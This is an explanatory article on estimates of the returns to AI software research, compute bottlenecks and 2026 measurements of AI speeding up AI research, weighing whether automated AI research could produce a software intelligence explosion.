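The estimates of 1.9 and 0.96 use the same rate of software progress, so nearly all of the difference comes from the input. OpenAI's combined input more than tripled each year, while the estimate from papers implies that the number of papers did not quite double. The gap is similar to the one between Intel and the whole chip industry. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding academic research would slow the growth of input and raise r. They also mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the big companies may contribute little because they often haven't been shown to work at the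 scale of the largest models.

### How fast is AI software improving?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of language models, and most later estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, collects estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 study, this guess includes post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

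The next table shows what happens to the OpenAI estimate if only the rate of software progress changes.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's interval) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3-fold (used by Ho and Whitfill) | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold (main estimate in a 2025 study by Ho and others) | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's interval) | 3.91 | 3.40 |

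The estimate of r crosses 1 when software efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.2 a year, just above the rate that Ho and Whitfill assumed. Ho writes that moving from 3-fold to 10-fold annual gains should raise existing estimates of r "several-fold". In this formula, the change roughly doubles them, which still puts r far above 1. The increase is no larger because r depends on the number of doublings in a year, and a 10-fold gain contains only about 2.1 times as many doublings as a 3-fold gain.

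But the newer rates are very uncertain. One common method measures how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Few models have both a known amount of training computation and comparable test results, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd figure. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the computation to train. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but the 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make its growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho is also unsure how fast software was improving before the recent expansion of post-training. If progress has sped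 up, combining a recent rate of progress with the growth of OpenAI's inputs since 2022 mixes two periods, and the assumption of steady growth is also wrong.

Newer figures for the input make much less difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. With software progress still at 3-fold and staff growth unchanged, r is about 1.08 for OpenAI and 0.91 for Anthropic. Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The cost of running a model is closer to the quantity in the threshold argument than the cost of training one, but cheaper hardware also lowers prices, so this figure can't simply replace the rate of software progress.

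Some of the measured progress may come from work that these estimates don't fully count. Ho argues that much of the progress comes from better training data, which AI companies now spend billions of dollars on. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Neither the paper count nor OpenAI's staff and computation fully includes the effort that goes into data. If that effort has grown faster than the inputs they do include, both estimates of r are too high.

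Growth in computing power may explain part of the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company would therefore have recorded rising efficiency by training larger models, even if it did no further research on the design. Extrapolating to runs of 10^23 operations, they estimated that efficiency improved 2.23-fold a year on average, mostly because of two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Putting that rate into the OpenAI formula would lower r to about 0.70, and even this would count some gains from scaling up as gains from research. But their experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result depends on extrapolating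 across five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI cautions that it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates.

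## Would AI systems that do AI research speed up their own progress, on these estimates?

In 2024, Epoch AI thought it very plausible that the returns to software research exceed one, but did not regard the data as strong evidence for a software singularity. Its main worry was that hardware and software have improved at similar rates. Faster chips may let researchers try algorithms that were impractical before, in which case some of the measured software progress would disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing. The threshold of r = 1 also strictly requires a measure of the cost of running a system, whereas the computer vision estimates measure how much computation it takes to train a system and the reinforcement learning estimates measure how much experience a system needs.

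### What the fitted exponents imply

If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, the Stockfish values of β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392 would make each doubling of efficiency take about 6 percent longer than the one before (2^(β−λ) ≈ 1.06). After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the doubling time would be only 80 percent longer than at the start. With the median values for computer vision, each doubling would take about 25 percent less time than the last. If the first took a year, the equation would give infinite efficiency after four years.

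These calculations begin once AI has taken over the research. The takeover itself could greatly increase research effort in a short time, and the immediate effect of this increase depends only on λ. The table shows how much a sudden thousandfold rise in effort would speed up progress.

| Source of λ | λ | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of economic studies | 0.2 | 4-fold |
| Stockfish | 0.392 | 15-fold |
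| Bloom and colleagues' assumption | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| Computer vision, posterior median | 1.41 | 17,000-fold |

A 17,000-fold increase in speed is implausible. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months, so research that much faster would double it every 23 minutes, less time than many experiments take to run. With a lower λ, the speedup still becomes implausible, but at a higher level of effort. With the Stockfish value, for example, a trillionfold rise in effort would speed up research 50,000-fold.

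The Jones law puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention the economist Phil Trammell's alternative, which is more realistic but harder to fit to data. In it, the current level of software limits how much additional research can achieve at one time.

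Another objection is that the law uses the number of researchers, while most people who worry about an intelligence explosion imagine AI systems becoming smarter. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably contribute little to AI research. Ho and Whitfill aren't sure which way this biases r. Greater intelligence may help research far more than greater numbers, which would raise r. But if output is measured by intelligence rather than efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly, which would lower r.

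A survey of only eight AI researchers gives a little evidence that researcher quality matters a great deal. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2025) cites their median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. With the Stockfish estimate of λ, a company would need almost a hundred times as many ordinary researchers to get the same speedup.

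### The case for acceleration

The fullest case for a software intelligence explosion comes from two papers by the research organisation Forethought that start from Epoch AI's estimates. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson begin with the r of 1.4 for computer vision and argue that it omits two sources of progress. One is post-training and other techniques whose gains multiply those from better training algorithms. They think these could raise r by up to a factor of two. The other is new capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture and which might double r again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

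They also make a rough check against algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of computer programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, but this is weak evidence about the returns to research because few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms.

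Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period of rapidly growing computing power. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and each increase in scale opened up new algorithms that nobody had looked for before. Both advantages would disappear on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson think researchers could partly make up for the loss by running smaller experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early.

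A range from 0.5 to 2 runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it does not favour acceleration over slowdown. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion is "at least decently likely", and they point out that progress could be very fast without one. If r is 0.7 and AI research has sped up enough for software to double in the first month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

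Training time could also slow progress, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion without preventing it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make its next run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Davidson and Houlden narrowed these guesses to a single median in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The table shows how they adjusted the estimate for computer vision.

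| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer gain access to new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
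| Subtract 0.5 | Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in computer vision. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. The factor of 2 has a weaker basis. Davidson and Houlden chose it as a value between 1.7, which small machine learning experiments suggested, and 2.5, which studies of human productivity suggested.

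They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median, and estimate the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent. That figure follows directly from the range they chose, because 58 percent of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 on a logarithmic scale lies above 1. A modest change to any one adjustment would be enough to push the chance below 50 percent.

The reduction for computing power is the easiest to question. Davidson and Houlden assume elsewhere in the paper that labour and computing power contribute equally to software research. If the two had grown equally fast in the past, half of the measured r would be due to computing power. That step would then cut the figure from 4 to 2 instead of to 3, and the final median would be about 0.8. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs,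 which grew along with hardware, so companies could not run more of these experiments.

Even with r at 1.2, the acceleration is mild. Davidson and Houlden's median exponent on research labour is 0.3 and their β is 0.25, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.97 times as long as the last. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Most of the speed in their median case comes from the initial jump when AI research is automated, which they expect to make software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimate a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

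### Is computing power a bottleneck?

Ho and Whitfill's calculation is much less favourable to an explosion. It uses the same weights for computing power and labour as their OpenAI estimate:

I = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If AI multiplies the labour while K stays fixed, doubling A raises research input by only 26 percent, and progress accelerates only if r/3 exceeds 1. Dividing by three takes their estimate from published papers from 1.9 to 0.63, and their estimate from OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 0.32. Faster measured progress hardly helps. If software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the OpenAI figure is still only 0.67 after the division.

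The calculation assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson replies that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and experiments would then both double, and the threshold for r would return to 1. If each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run only 1.41 times as many experiments, the threshold would be 1.5.

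The answer therefore depends heavily on how large experiments need to be. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and researchers can find out only by testing it at close to the size of the largest models. If companies use every gain in efficiency to train more capable models, these tests take as much computing power as before. Software progress would then increase the number of researchers but not the number of useful experiments they can run.

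Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They used the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in computing power per worker when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the usual condition of r > 1 applies. If it is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas condition applies. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

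Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so quickly, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

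The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research computing as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The first version has better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the regression completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

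Before these estimates existed, sceptics had to use figures from other industries. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculated that if the elasticity were 0.7 and labour and computing power were equally important at the start, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates put the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

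Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 times is implausible and one below 30 times unlikely, because researchers could gain so much from better ideas, smaller experiments and more efficient code. Factories have few comparable opportunities. The economic studies also cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, so long-run elasticities are closer to 1. A commenter on Davidson's post added that the maximum depends on an arbitrary starting point. If only one slow researcher worked on AI, the same formula would wrongly imply that no number of additional researchers could make progress more than a few times faster.

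Davidson's most persuasive evidence is that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though fewer experiments are possible at the scale of the largest training runs, which have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. However, if much of the measured improvement came from training larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, this history is weaker evidence of what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation within a year.

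Erdil and Besiroglu have come to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. These views can both be true in their survey's model of an economy that reinvests its output. In that model, explosive growth requires only that r and the exponent on capital, α, add up to more than 1. If machines can do all the work, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles output, so α is close to 1 and even the US economy's r of 0.25 is more than enough.

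### Measured speed-ups in 2026

Until recently, nobody had good evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Estimates for programming vary widely. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited a study by the evaluation organisation METR that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an Anthropic staff survey in which the average answer was 4 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

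After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR found most useful.

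Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that these findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, an effect that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 on labour, speeding up software progress that much would take about six times as much research labour. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would prefer to a team of the best human researchers.

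A single measurement of this kind gives the initial speed-up, which depends on λ and on how much research AI adds. It doesn't give r, because it contains no information about β. Even a series of rising measurements would be ambiguous while people still do part of the work, because AI's contribution grows both when the systems improve and when they take over more tasks. The second source of growth ends once AI does everything. With the Stockfish values, measurements during the transition to full automation would show a large acceleration even though r is 0.825 throughout. A thousandfold rise in research effort during the transition would make progress 15 times as fast. Ten doublings later, progress would have slowed but would still be about 8 times as fast as before the transition.

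According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding bears more directly on r because it is some evidence against a very large β or a severe shortage of computing power at the current pace. But progress can hold steady or rise even with a large β if research input grows quickly enough, and Anthropic's staff, computing power and AI assistance may all have grown. Estimating r would require figures for each of them.

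The most dramatic forecasts therefore still assume an answer to the question about r. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple model by Davidson, one of several that Lifland and colleagues use, also predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity is possible.
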